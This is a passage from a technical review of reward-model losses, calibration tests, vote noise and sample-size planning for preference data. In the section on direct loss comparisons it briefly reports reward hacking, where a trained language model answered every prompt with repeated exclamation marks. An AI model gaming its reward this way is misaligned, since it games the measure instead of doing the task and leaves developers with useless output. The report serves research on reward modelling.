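An error that looks like scale on one prompt may differ across prompts. When 80 percent of annotators prefer the long answers, the choice loss needs a temperature of 0.5 to get the pair shares right. On a prompt with only one long answer and one short answer, it is already correct at a temperature of 1. One temperature for the whole dataset would be a compromise between the two. A better diagnostic is to fit separate temperatures for candidate sets with and without near copies and compare them.

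Votes on chatbots suggest that the same score gap may not imply the same odds for every kind of pair. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. They gave each language model one Bradley-Terry score and estimated a multiplier on the score gap for each kind of pair. Relative to unrelated models, the multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of the same model (95 percent interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win probability of 70 percent to 76 percent.

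Bakshi and colleagues' explanation is that people compare similar answers on the few details in which they differ. Much of what makes an annotator like or dislike one answer applies equally to the other, so it cancels out. In their newer dataset, similarity of wording predicted the multiplier so well that knowing which models were related added little, but this didn't hold in the older dataset.

These scores rate whole language models, averaged over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues therefore treat the same effect in reward models as a hypothesis. They found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs of summaries written by the same language model, but it did not appear when they looked only at the training part of that dataset.

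Temperature scaling corrects only the probabilities for comparisons between responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for uses that need a probability for a single response, such as safety filters.

### Adding a near copy

The crossed test measures the models' errors but doesn't show why they occur. One could test the proposed cause directly by adding a near copy of one response to a candidate set and seeing how people's choices among the other responses change.

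Under the softmax, adding A2 to a set with A1 and B can't change the odds between A1 and B. But in the 60–40 example, adding A2 doubles B's odds against A1 from 40:60 to 40:30, because half of A1's supporters switch to A2 and none of B's do. That is a shift of ln 2, or 0.69, in log odds. If adding A2 doesn't change these odds for real annotators, this effect gives no reason to prefer one loss to the other.

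A developer who has complete rankings can run a version of the test without collecting more data, because the rankings already contain both the pair shares and the first-choice shares. But this version can't detect whether the presence of A2 changes how people judge A1 and B. Detecting that requires showing different candidate sets to randomly chosen groups of annotators.

Bakshi and colleagues ran such an experiment with language models as judges. Eight language models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and four other models repeatedly picked the best of two or three answers. The researchers compared two kinds of three-answer set. Both contained answers from two unrelated models. The third answer came from either a close relative of the first model or a model from a third, unrelated company. The researchers matched these two models in strength, because a judge that sometimes picks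 a position at random could otherwise create a false shift.

When a second answer from a related model was added, the log odds of the unrelated answer against the first one rose by 0.10 on average (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.16), and they rose for all four judges. This is about a seventh of the shift for perfect copies, but answers from related models can differ a good deal. The average also pools choices across prompts, which can produce a shift even when the softmax holds on every prompt, if the two related models do well on the same prompts. Within prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09), and it was clearly positive for only two of the four judges.

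The within-prompt figure matters more for reward models, which score responses to a given prompt. But repeated answers from one language model vary only through random sampling, so the experiment leaves out the lasting differences in human taste that drive the 60–40 example. Bakshi and colleagues also looked at PRISM, where 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Ratings of related models' answers tended to rise and fall together. In people's choices, a near-copy shift was clear only for two versions of Anthropic's Claude, 2.0 and 2.1 (0.40, interval 0.08 to 0.69). Evidence for the effect in humans is therefore limited, and an experiment with deliberately written near copies would help.

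Near copies can also test the training method. Halpern and colleagues' survey gives the formal requirement that when a near copy of a response is added, the two should get nearly equal rewards and the rewards of unrelated responses should hardly change. Checking this requires retraining the reward model with the copy in its training data, because adding the copy only to a test set can't change a standard reward model's other scores.

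### Selection across prompts

None of the tests so far can check whether a prompt's overall score level is sensible. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) describes a test for developers who use reward models to filter training data. The test pools responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores (usually 30 percent) and averages their ratings from a source outside the reward model. It reports accuracy within prompts separately.

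Their main experiment used HelpSteer, in which annotators rated the helpfulness of single responses from 0 to 4. They trained reward models to predict these ratings with a squared-error loss, split into two terms. The first covers differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second is the squared gap between the model's mean score for the prompt and the prompt's mean rating. They trained one version with the correct mean ratings, one with mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and one without the mean term. Without that term, the loss, like the pairwise loss, doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a prompt's scores.

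They trained each version five times on four-response groups from 5,239 prompts, at two model sizes, and tested it on 1,123 other prompts:

| Model size | Training | Accuracy within prompts | Mean rating of selected responses, relative to correct means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | correct means | 73.4% | 0 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | no mean term | 74.2% | −0.095 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | correct means | 75.3% | 0 |
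| 1.7 billion parameters | no mean term | 76.1% | −0.118 |

The models without a mean term were the most accurate within prompts but selected lower-rated responses across prompts. The intervals for both rating differences exclude zero, and the direction was the same in all five repetitions. Shuffling the means among prompts also lowered the ratings of the selected responses, by 0.122 and 0.111 points. So the benefit comes from matching each prompt with its own mean, not just from having a mean term in the loss.

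In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed only the models' offsets, by subtracting from each score the mean score of 12 separately generated responses to the same prompt. This can't affect any comparison within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six open reward models they tested. Responses selected using the original scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection.

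Three of these six models, including the one with the largest drop, learned from pairwise preferences. Their prompt offsets therefore contained useful information even though the pairwise loss doesn't fit offsets directly. This may be because the same network scores every prompt. If it learns to penalise a fault by comparing responses to the same prompt, it will also give low scores to all the responses to a prompt when they share that fault.

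Poolwise can separate rating regression from the pairwise loss, because regression penalises errors in prompt offsets and the pairwise loss does not. In a comparison on HelpSteer2 pairs with the larger model, regression selected responses rated 0.180 points higher than Bradley-Terry training did. The two methods also used different targets and separately tuned settings, so offsets may not account for the whole difference. But the test isn't designed to separate the pairwise loss from the choice loss, because both ignore prompt offsets, as does the full-ranking loss. If models trained with these losses selected different responses across prompts, the cause could be their rankings within prompts or accidental differences in their offsets, and the test would not measure which model had the better probabilities.

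### Which test suits which use

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Scale and prompt offsets can't affect the result, so what matters is accuracy at the top of the order. This fits Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's HelpSteer2 experiment, in which correct means improved selection across prompts by 0.078 points over shuffled means, but improved best-of-four selection by only 0.021, with an interval that includes zero. The most direct test is to have people rate the selected responses or compare them with a baseline.

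Pair shares seem better than first-choice shares for testing best-of-n selection, because a user who receives only one response does not choose from the set. In the 60–40 example, a test that counts first choices gives the higher score to the model that selects B.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model does depend on scale, because inflated scores act like a weaker penalty. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a correct score gap of 0.41 multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by about 58. The gap of 0.61 learned from majorities of three multiplies them by about 450. Raising the penalty strength to 0.15 brings the factor back to about 58, so a developer who tunes the penalty may correct a wrong scale without noticing it. No single penalty can correct gaps that are too large on some prompts and too small on others. Pair log loss after a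 temperature refit is therefore a more useful test here than raw log loss.

Scale can also affect how fast the language model learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for responses that the language model is likely to write. They prove a lower bound on training time that is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. Dividing all the scores by ten divides the variance by a hundred, which multiplies the bound by about 4.6 if nothing else changes. In a simplified setting, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to improve the language model than an almost completely inaccurate one.

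This can conflict with calibration. If people are nearly evenly divided over a language model's typical responses, a calibrated reward model scores those responses similarly, and training is slow. An overconfident reward model may speed up training by exaggerating small majorities, so fast improvement during reinforcement learning is not evidence that a reward model has the right probabilities. Reward variance also depends on the language model, so a reward model that separates one model's responses well may barely separate another's. For reinforcement learning, pair tests should use responses from the language model the developer intends to train, and should be repeated as its responses change.

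Some developers need the probabilities themselves, for example to flag answers that would divide users or to predict which of several suggested replies people will pick. The crossed test measures these probabilities directly, and the developer's intended use determines which column of results matters.

Filtering across prompts depends on offsets, so it needs a test like Poolwise. Scale doesn't matter as long as the developer keeps a fixed fraction of the pool. A fixed score threshold is less reliable, because score levels differ between datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30 percent of responses in one half of their HelpSteer test data. The same thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half, but in HelpSteer2 they kept 46 to 60 percent of responses for five of the six reward models.

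## How should a test be scored when its own votes are few and split?

The errors calculated above for the crossed test apply when the developer knows the true shares, but a real test has only a few votes per item. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A1 to B, a sample of three votes can only show a share of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent.

### Noise in the votes

Let p be the true share, q the model's prediction, and v the fraction of n independent votes that go to the first response. The squared gap between the prediction and the votes expands to

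(q − v)² = (q − p)² + 2(q − p)(p − v) + (p − v)²

Because v equals p on average, the middle term averages zero. The last term averages to the variance of v, so

expected (q − v)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

With one vote per item, this is the formula given earlier for the Brier score. More votes shrink the second term, which is the noise. With a true share of 60 percent and three votes, the noise term is 0.24/3 = 0.08, nearly three times the choice-loss model's share error of 0.029 on A1 against B. For first choices, the noise terms of the three responses add up to 0.22, while the all-pairs model's error is 0.034.

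Halpern and colleagues prove the same result for an error averaged over a whole dataset. On average, the measured error equals the true error plus a constant that depends on the annotators and the number of votes but not on the model. They also show that with enough pairs, the measured errors of all the models under consideration come close to their true errors plus this constant. Choosing the model with the lowest measured error is therefore sound, even though the measured error is higher than the true error.

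When two models face the same votes, the constant cancels, as it does with single votes:

(q₁ − v)² − (q₂ − v)² = (q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + q₂ − 2v)

The right-hand side contains v but not v², so its average depends only on the average of v, which is p. The expected difference therefore equals the difference in share error. The table shows this for A1 against B with three votes, where all-pairs training predicts 60 percent and the choice loss predicts 43 percent.

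| Votes for A1 | Probability | All-pairs error | Choice-loss error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 6.4% | 0.360 | 0.184 | −0.176 |
| 1 of 3 | 28.8% | 0.071 | 0.009 | −0.062 |
| 2 of 3 | 43.2% | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| 3 of 3 | 21.6% | 0.160 | 0.327 | 0.167 |
| average | | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.029 |

The model with the correct prediction has the larger error on 35 percent of such pairs, but its average error is lower by the right amount. Having few votes makes the comparison less precise but doesn't bias it. The same is true of log loss, which is also linear in the votes.

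The cancellation works only if the number of votes on a pair doesn't depend on how people voted. Tamber and colleagues collected at least three votes on each of PrivacyAlign's 200 test pairs, and more on contested ones. These extra votes can shift the average vote share (from 60 to 61.6 percent in the simple scheme described earlier), and the test would compare the models against the shifted figure. If the dataset records the order of the votes, scoring only the first three on each pair avoids the problem. PrivacyAlign's test pairs have 3.35 votes on average, so this would discard about a tenth of the votes.

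### Estimating the error itself

A developer may also want to know how large a model's share error is, not just which model has less of it. This requires subtracting the noise term, which depends on the unknown p. In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), Mimori, Sasada and colleagues derive an unbiased estimate for medical diagnoses on which experts disagree. For a pair of responses it is

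(q − v)² − v(1 − v)/(n − 1)

Their version adds up both outcomes, which doubles every term. The divisor is n − 1 because v(1 − v) is on average too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. On the 60–40 pair, the correction is 0.111 when three votes are split, which happens 72 percent of the time, and zero when they are unanimous, so it averages 0.08, as it should. The correction needs at least two votes, because with one the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

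Corrected errors can be negative on individual items. If the model predicts 60 percent and the vote is two to one, the corrected error is 0.004 − 0.111 = −0.107. Replacing such values with zero would bring the bias back, so they have to stay in the average.

Mimori and colleagues checked the method on simulated data with a predictor that knew every true probability. With two or five labels per item, the uncorrected error was well above zero, and the corrected error was much closer to zero. They drew the true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, so the noise term in the uncorrected error averages 0.083 per outcome with two labels and 0.033 with five.

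Agreement rates give a quick estimate of the noise. Two randomly chosen annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is half the disagreement rate. Annotators in PrivacyAlign agree 78 percent of the time, so even a model that predicted every p exactly would have a Brier score of about 0.11 on single votes.

### Majority labels and other distorted targets

Baan and colleagues start from the requirement that a model should count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts the human vote shares exactly. Expected calibration error against majority labels fails this requirement, as they showed with their oracle. Switching to a proper scoring rule doesn't help if the test still uses majority labels. Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer one response, and the label is the majority of five votes. The label favours that response 94 percent of the time, so a model that predicts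 94 percent gets the best Brier score. A model that correctly predicts 80 percent scores 0.020 worse.

This bias depends on the prediction, so it doesn't cancel when two models are scored on the same labels. In such a test, a reward model trained on majority labels will tend to beat one trained on individual votes, because the training and the test inflate confidence in the same way. Fitting a temperature to majority labels has the same effect.

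Soft labels can be distorted too. In *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues apply a softmax to vote counts on hate speech, which turns a three-to-two vote into 73 and 27 percent. If the true share is 60 percent, targets computed this way from five votes average 64 percent, so a test that used them would favour mildly overconfident models.

The absolute gap between predicted and observed vote shares, which Baan and colleagues use, works well with the 100 votes per item in their data, but it can favor overconfident predictions when votes are few. If an item has one vote and the true share is 80 percent, a prediction of 80 percent has an average absolute gap of 0.32, while a prediction of 100 percent has an average of only 0.20. The squared gap avoids this because its average is smallest when the prediction equals the true share.

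When each item has many votes, errors on individual items can reveal more than the average error. Baan and colleagues found that temperature scaling left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer with almost none. To estimate how small the errors could realistically be, they used a sample of 20 of each item's 100 votes as a prediction. Two such sets of predictions had almost the same distribution of errors, while the errors of the text classifier RoBERTa reached much higher values, with or without temperature scaling.

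### Biases of expected calibration error

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, describe two opposite biases that come from the bins in expected calibration error.

Wide bins hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. When Kumar and colleagues used 15 bins, an image classifier's calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large.

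Narrow bins contain few votes, so their observed frequencies are noisy. Expected calibration error averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed frequencies, so noise in either direction counts as error. If a test has 200 pairs with one vote each, split evenly into ten bins, and a perfectly calibrated model predicts around 70 percent for each pair, the observed frequency in each bin has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error would then be about 0.08 from noise alone. With 2,000 pairs, it would still be about 0.026.

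Unlike the noise in the Brier score, this bias doesn't cancel when models are compared, because they sort the same pairs into different bins. A model that predicts 50 percent for every pair puts all 200 votes into one bin. If the order of the responses is random, its expected calibration error averages only 0.03, so it would look better calibrated than the perfect model.

Kumar and colleagues analyse a correction from meteorology for the version that squares the gaps. It subtracts r(1 − r)/(m − 1) from the squared gap in each bin, where r is the observed frequency and m is the number of votes. This is the earlier correction applied to bins instead of items. They prove that with it, the number of votes needed grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than linearly. When pairs have several votes each, votes on the same pair are not independent draws from the bin, so Mimori and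 colleagues' version uses the spread of the pairs' vote shares within the bin.

Other work concerns the bins. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives the number of bins that minimises its bound on the bias. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted recalibration function. For the absolute error, this function only has to show whether each prediction is too high or too low. These methods improve the measurement of calibration, but none measures share error. The Brier score or log loss on votes is the safer choice for comparing losses.

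### How many prompts?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that comparisons of language models need proper statistical inference. For two reward models scored on the same prompts, the calculation starts from the difference between their scores on each prompt. The number of prompts needed is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences / average difference to detect)²

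The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference between equally good models, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. To detect a difference of 0.005 in the Brier score when the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, a developer needs 7.85 × 20², or about 3,100 prompts. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many prompts.

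A standard deviation of 0.1 in the score difference between two models is plausible for single votes. If their predictions differ by 10 points on a 60–40 pair, the vote alone causes a standard deviation of 2 × 0.1 × √0.24, or 0.098. The larger errors in the crossed test are easier to detect. About 260 pairs like A1 against B, where the score difference is 0.029, would be enough with one vote each, but ordinary test sets may contain few such pairs.

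Existing test sets are small by this standard. If the standard deviation is 0.1, PrivacyAlign's 200 test pairs are enough to reliably detect only differences of 0.02 or more. The 1,000 prompts that Halpern and colleagues held out from HelpSteer2 are enough to detect differences of about 0.009 or more.

A comparison of two models should use the same prompts and votes for both. When a model correctly gives a response an 80 percent chance of winning a vote, its Brier score varies from vote to vote with a standard deviation of 0.24. If two such models were tested on separate prompts, detecting a difference of 0.005 in their average scores would take about 36,000 prompts for each.

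### Resampling by prompt and by annotator

The formula treats each prompt's difference as independent of the others, but the six pairs from a ranking of four responses are not independent, because they share texts and an annotator. The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each prompt before applying the formula.

Bootstrapping does this without a formula. A program draws prompts at random with replacement until it has as many as the original test, keeps all the pairs and votes of each drawn prompt, and recalculates the difference between the models. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results forms a confidence interval. There is no need to resample the votes separately, because the variation between prompts already includes their noise. Resampling votes within each pair would work badly here, because with three votes the resampled shares have on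 average only two thirds of the correct variance. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) recommends about 20 votes or more for this kind of resampling.

Resampling prompts is not enough when the same annotators vote on many of them. If five annotators are drawn from a population with a lasting 60–40 split, there is a 32 percent chance, as calculated earlier, that most of them side with the minority. If that happens in a test on 3,000 pairs like A1 against B, the choice-loss model scores better than the all-pairs model, even though the all-pairs model predicts the correct share. Each annotator votes the same way on every prompt, so resampling the prompts gives a very narrow interval around the wrong answer.

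Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect in simulations built from real ratings. One simulated model drew its answers from the human ratings, and the other did the same but had 30 percent of its answers changed at random. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings in total, a test that resampled raters separately for each conversation gave a p-value of 0.019 for the difference in accuracy. When the test instead resampled whole raters, keeping each person's ratings together, the p-value rose to 0.045. In another dataset, the same group of people had rated all 20 social media comments in a batch. When the test kept these batches together, it needed 2,500 ratings to detect the difference in accuracy, up from 500.

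In most preference datasets, each annotator sees only some of the prompts. A developer can then calculate the variance of the result separately by resampling prompts, annotators and single votes. Adding the first two variances and subtracting the third gives an estimate that covers variation in both prompts and annotators without counting the noise of single votes twice. This requires annotator identifiers and enough annotators for the resampling to be meaningful.

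### Held-out prompts and held-out annotators

The way a developer divides the data determines which failures the test can detect.

| Prompts in the test | Annotators in the test | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| new | same as in training | whether predictions carry over to new texts |
| same as in training | new | whether predictions carry over to other people |
| new | new | both |

The usual method, which Halpern and colleagues used, is to hold out prompts. All the pairs from one prompt have to go on the same side of the split, or the model may have seen the test responses during training. But if the same annotators labeled both sides, a model that has learned their shared habits will do well on the test even if other people have different habits.

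Testing with new annotators on old prompts reveals whether a model has memorised the training votes, because new votes on the same pairs will often differ. However, good results would not show that the model can handle new texts.

Testing on new prompts and new annotators comes closest to actual use, where both will be new, but it leaves fewer votes for training and very few for testing. If a developer holds out 20 percent of the prompts and 20 percent of the annotators, and the votes are spread evenly, 64 percent of the votes remain for training and only 4 percent come from new people judging new prompts. In a dataset the size of MultiPref, with 9,413 pairs and four votes each, that 4 percent is about 1,500 votes. Rotating the held-out parts would eventually test on every vote, but each rotation requires training all the reward models again.

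The remaining votes let the developer score the same model on the held-out prompts against the old and new annotators separately. If the model does clearly better with the old annotators, it has learned something specific to them. The developer should divide the annotators into these two groups at random, because a split by country or vendor would instead test whether predictions carry over between populations that may differ.

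### More prompts or more votes?

In *Don't Label Twice* (2024), Dorner and Hardt study how to distribute a fixed number of labels across items to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers. They define the correct answer as the majority view of the whole annotator population. They prove that, when the total number of labels is large enough, one label on each of many items is better than a majority vote on fewer items. A numerical search over more than four billion settings suggested that this also holds when the total is small.

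For the same number of labels, collecting three per item instead of one leaves a third as many items, so the better classifier's average advantage per item would have to grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, to compensate. Taking the majority of three labels raises that advantage by a factor of at most 1.5, which is not enough. The theorem has exceptions when label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, when majority voting improves the labels mostly where that helps the better one, and when unlabelled items are expensive.

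Dorner and Hardt's result concerns accuracy, but a similar argument applies to Brier differences. The variance of the average difference over N prompts with n votes each is (V + W/n)/N, where V is the variance of the true difference between prompts and W is the noise variance of a single vote. For a fixed total of N × n votes, this is smallest when n is 1, though the advantage can be slight. If the standard deviation is 0.03 between prompts and 0.1 for the noise in a single vote, one vote on each of 3,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.0019, and three votes on each of 1,000 prompts give 0.0021. With these values, if preparing a new prompt costs as much as a vote, about three votes per prompt is better.

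Pandita and colleagues summarise earlier work, some of it their own, that reached the opposite conclusion, that collecting more than ten votes per item gives more reliable results than adding items. Differences in their set-up probably explain this. Their simulated models produce a sample of answers for each item, and this sample grows with the number of human votes, so extra votes also reduce the noise in the models' output. A reward model's predicted probability has no such noise. Several of their measures also use absolute gaps between distributions, in which the noise from few votes doesn't cancel.

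Measuring absolute share error requires repeated votes on the same pair. A model that predicts a 60 percent share for the first response in every pair is perfect if annotators split 60–40 on every pair. The same model has a share error of 0.24 if annotators unanimously prefer the first response on 60 percent of the pairs and the second on the rest. With one vote per pair, both populations produce the same distribution of votes, so adding more pairs cannot distinguish them. With two votes per pair, annotators agree 52 percent of the time in the first population and always in the second.

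A developer can therefore collect one vote on most prompts and a second vote on a random subset, then use all the prompts to compare models and the subset to estimate the noise. The subset should be random because collecting second votes only on pairs that look contested would overestimate the noise and therefore underestimate the share error.

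## What have direct comparisons of the losses found?

No published comparison of the losses appears to test the theory about disagreement directly. Such a test would use each loss to train the same base model on the same data, labeled by annotators who disagree, and then score the models' probabilities against those annotators' votes. Most comparisons instead measure how well a model ranks responses or how well another system performs after training on its rewards, and some change the model's architecture along with its loss.

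### The case for measuring only rankings

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to identify good responses, so it can learn any scores that rank responses in the same order as the true reward. They call this property order consistency. Both the Bradley-Terry model and an ordinary binary classifier trained to recognise winning responses have it. They compared these approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, with six base language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise, and recommend the classifier as a more flexible alternative.

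Best-of-n selection needs only the right order, but two models that rank responses in the same order can imply different probabilities. Suppose response A beats response B in 80 percent of comparisons. A classifier that judges each response alone learns that A wins 80 percent of the time and B wins 20 percent. In log odds, their scores are 1.39 and −1.39, a gap of 2.77, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a 94 percent chance that A beats B. A model trained with the pairwise loss would learn a gap of 1.39 and predict the correct 80 percent. Both models have the same accuracy, so they would score equally well in a comparison based on order consistency.

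Sun and colleagues also derive the Bradley-Terry formula from scores with Gumbel errors, but they treat each error as an annotator's fixed personal bias, so individual annotators don't choose at random. The derivation requires these biases to be independent across responses, which is implausible for near copies, because someone who likes one long answer will probably like a paraphrase of it too.

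### Choice loss, full rankings and pairs

The largest reported advantage for a choice loss comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained reward models for images and video on a subset of 73,000 preference samples. One version processed all the candidate responses together and was trained with the choice loss, while the other scored each response separately and was trained with the pairwise loss. The table shows their accuracy in percent on four benchmarks of response pairs and two where the task is to pick the best of four responses.

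| Base model | Training | Pairs | Best of four | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | joint scoring, choice loss | 72.3 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| Molmo2-4B | separate scoring, pairwise loss | 61.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | joint scoring, choice loss | 71.1 | 53.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | separate scoring, pairwise loss | 72.0 | 45.1 | 63.0 |

Joint scoring may account for most of the 11-point gap on Molmo2-4B. In the full collection that the subset was drawn from, 65 percent of samples have only two responses, and the two losses are identical on those samples. If the subset has a similar mix, the losses differed on only about a third of the training samples, while joint scoring affected all of them.

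The Qwen results look more like the conflict that the theory predicts, with the pairwise loss slightly ahead on pairs and the choice loss well ahead on sets of four. But the choice-loss model led by 6.8 points on one of the four pair benchmarks, and Molmo2-4B doesn't show the same pattern. The two Qwen models may also have been trained on different amounts of data. The choice-loss model has the same accuracy as the Qwen model in the paper's main results on five of the six benchmarks, and differs by 0.3 points on the sixth. If the main Qwen model was trained on all 436,000 samples, as the main Molmo model was, it is probably the same model as the choice-loss one, which would mean the choice loss had six times as much data as the pairwise loss.

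Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of a loss in one ablation, an experiment that changes a single component. They trained the joint-scoring Molmo model with the full-ranking loss instead of the choice loss, and average accuracy fell from 64.8 to 63.8 percent. They suggest that learning to identify the best response works better than modelling the whole order. However, the entire difference comes from VL-RewardBench, where the choice loss led by 6.2 points. On the other five benchmarks, the averages were 65.3 and 65.4 percent. Three of the alternative activation functions they tried in the small network that produces the scores also lowered accuracy by up to one percentage point. The paper does not isolate the choice loss from the pairwise loss, which would require either a joint-scoring model trained on pairs or a separate-scoring model trained with the choice loss.

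Yang and colleagues then used both kinds of reward model for reinforcement learning. On the open-ended benchmark WildVision, the language model's win rate rose from 54.6 to 60.2 percent with the joint-scoring reward model, and to 55.8 percent with the separate-scoring one. Two of the four attempts with the separate-scoring model ended in reward hacking, and in one of those two the language model answered every prompt with repeated exclamation marks. None of the four used the same learning rate and penalty strength as the joint-scoring run, so the settings may have contributed to the difference.

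Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) isolate the effect of the loss better in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a robot-learning study. They trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-capable model, ranked three, four or five images of the scene by how close the task was to completion. They trained the reward model with either the full-ranking loss or the pairwise loss on all pairs in each ranking, using the same number of rankings and the same sampling procedure for both. The table shows how often the arm completed each task after training, averaged over five random seeds, with the full-ranking loss first and all pairs second.

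| Images per ranking | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| 4 | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
| 5 | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% |

Training on all pairs did better than the full-ranking loss in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54 percent overall, against 52 percent. The largest difference in favour of the full-ranking loss, on the button task with five images, had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after correction for nine comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues still treat this difference as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help, although they advise caution.

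The experiment could have detected only very large differences, because the standard errors of the success rates reached 22 points. It would have missed an efficiency advantage as small as the one that Zhu and colleagues' theorem implies. In a further test with a quarter as many rankings, the full-ranking loss had success rates of 0, 65, 15, 85 and 80 percent on the five seeds, while the all-pairs loss had 0, 95, 100, 0 and 80 percent. The amount of information in the labels had no clear effect either. Replacing each ranking of five images with a single comparison of two left a tenth as many pairs. The arm then succeeded 89, 39 and 38 percent of the time on the three tasks, compared with 89, 47 and 7 percent when trained on all pairs from the rankings.

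The rankings also differed between the two losses, because each reward model influenced what the arm did next and therefore which images GPT-5.6 Luna ranked later. A single model supplied all the labels, so the study contains no disagreement between people. It measured task success and did not test calibration.

### Measured calibration

Thies and colleagues measured calibration, mostly on models that predict how someone will rank a fixed list of items. One of their two real datasets has 170 rankings of six German political parties, which the models predict from 46 features based on survey answers. The other has 602 rankings of 15 films, which the researchers derived from star ratings. They measured expected calibration error on pairs, triples and the top places, using five-fold cross-validation.

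Separate classifiers for each of the 15 pairs of parties or 105 pairs of films gave the best-calibrated pairwise predictions. A Plackett-Luce model trained with the full-ranking loss was generally poorly calibrated. Thies and colleagues attribute the classifiers' advantage to learning from pairs. But the classifiers were also decision trees recalibrated with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to a model's outputs, while the Plackett-Luce model was a neural network without recalibration. The result therefore doesn't show that the pairwise loss would calibrate a neural reward model better.

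In a second comparison, the researchers kept the trees and the recalibration the same but converted the direct predictors' probabilities into one score per item, using an algorithm that fits Bradley-Terry scores. Calibration on pairs became poor. One score per item can't reproduce 105 separately estimated probabilities unless their log odds sum to zero around every cycle of items, which is unlikely with only a few hundred rankings. Some of the error may also come from the scale of the scores, because the researchers did not recalibrate them after the conversion. The result fits the theory that a single score limits calibration whichever loss produced it, but it doesn't show how large the error would be for a reward model.

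These datasets also differ from preference data for chatbots. Each ranking has its own features, so the models predict one ranking per case rather than how a population's preferences divide on one prompt. In eight additional datasets, the rankings come from sorting a simple classifier's class probabilities, so they contain no human disagreement. Direct pair predictors were usually the best calibrated there as well. The main exceptions were four datasets with only three or four items, where a classifier that treats each complete ranking as a separate class did best.

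Thies and colleagues also tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. All the models were trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the test compares models rather than losses. The researchers converted the scores of the four responses into first-choice probabilities and grouped the predictions into ten bins. Calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with accuracy, as mentioned earlier. The correlation was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a small error in the last two categories can ruin an answer, which makes a model's confidence a poor guide to correctness.

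(The formula they print for a response's first-choice probability divides its reward by the sum of the four rewards. This equals the softmax only if the rewards are already exponentials of the scores. Raw Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so they would not always give valid probabilities.)

A low calibration error on this benchmark doesn't mean that a model's probabilities match how annotators split between responses. Suppose a model always gives the correct response a probability of 70 percent and each of the other three 10 percent. A quarter of its predictions are 30 points too low and the rest are 10 points too high, so its expected calibration error is 0.15. A model that gives every response 25 percent has an error of zero. If annotators split 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent over these responses, the first model would match them exactly but still count as underconfident on the benchmark.

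### Ratings and differences between ratings

A developer with ratings of single responses can fit the ratings themselves or the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using squared errors. Its results bear on the pairwise, choice and full-ranking losses because fitting differences, like using those losses, ignores prompt offsets.

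If e_j is the model's error on response j, and ē is its average error over the n responses to a prompt, then

sum over all pairs of (e_j − e_k)² = n × sum over all responses of (e_j − ē)²

Fitting differences is therefore the same as fitting ratings after removing the average error on each prompt. This helps when some prompts get higher ratings for reasons the model can't represent. A model trained directly on the ratings may distort its response scores to fit those higher ratings, and more data won't remove the distortion.

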